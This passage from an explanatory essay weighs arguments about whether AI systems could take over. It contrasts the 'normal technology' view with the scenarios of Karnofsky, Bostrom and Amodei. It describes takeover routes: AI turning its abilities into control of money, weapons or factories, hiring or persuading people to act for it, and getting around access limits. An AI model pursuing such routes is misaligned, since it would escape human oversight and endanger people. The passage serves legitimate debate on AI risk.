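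Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that intelligence alone does not give power. Karnofsky's argument and the argument from superior intelligence both require AI systems to turn their abilities into control of money, weapons or factories, a step that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. If people can prevent that step, the number of copies could rise a thousandfold while the number of armed machines stayed at zero.

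Amodei doubts that the lack of a body would be much of a barrier. AI systems could improve robots or build their own. People already do a great deal for others they have never met, so an AI system might hire or persuade people to act for it. The disagreement is largely about access, which governments and companies can limit by deciding which machines and accounts AI systems may control. Such limits protect people only if AI systems cannot get around them.

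*What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), an annotated keynote from AI as Normal Technology, defends the normal-technology view unless and until there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems recursively improving themselves. Bostrom had a similar development in mind, so the two sides disagree partly about how likely it is.

A commenter on *The Bullseye Framework*, a post arguing against AI doom, raises another objection. To take over, a single AI system would have to be better than the vast majority of people and other AI agents, and the commenter thinks the gains from specialisation make this extremely unlikely. This objection is stronger against one all-powerful system than against Karnofsky's scenario, because different copies can specialise too. Amodei expects that developers could adapt groups of copies to particular tasks. The objection would be stronger against Karnofsky's scenario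 if people also had specialised AI systems working for them.
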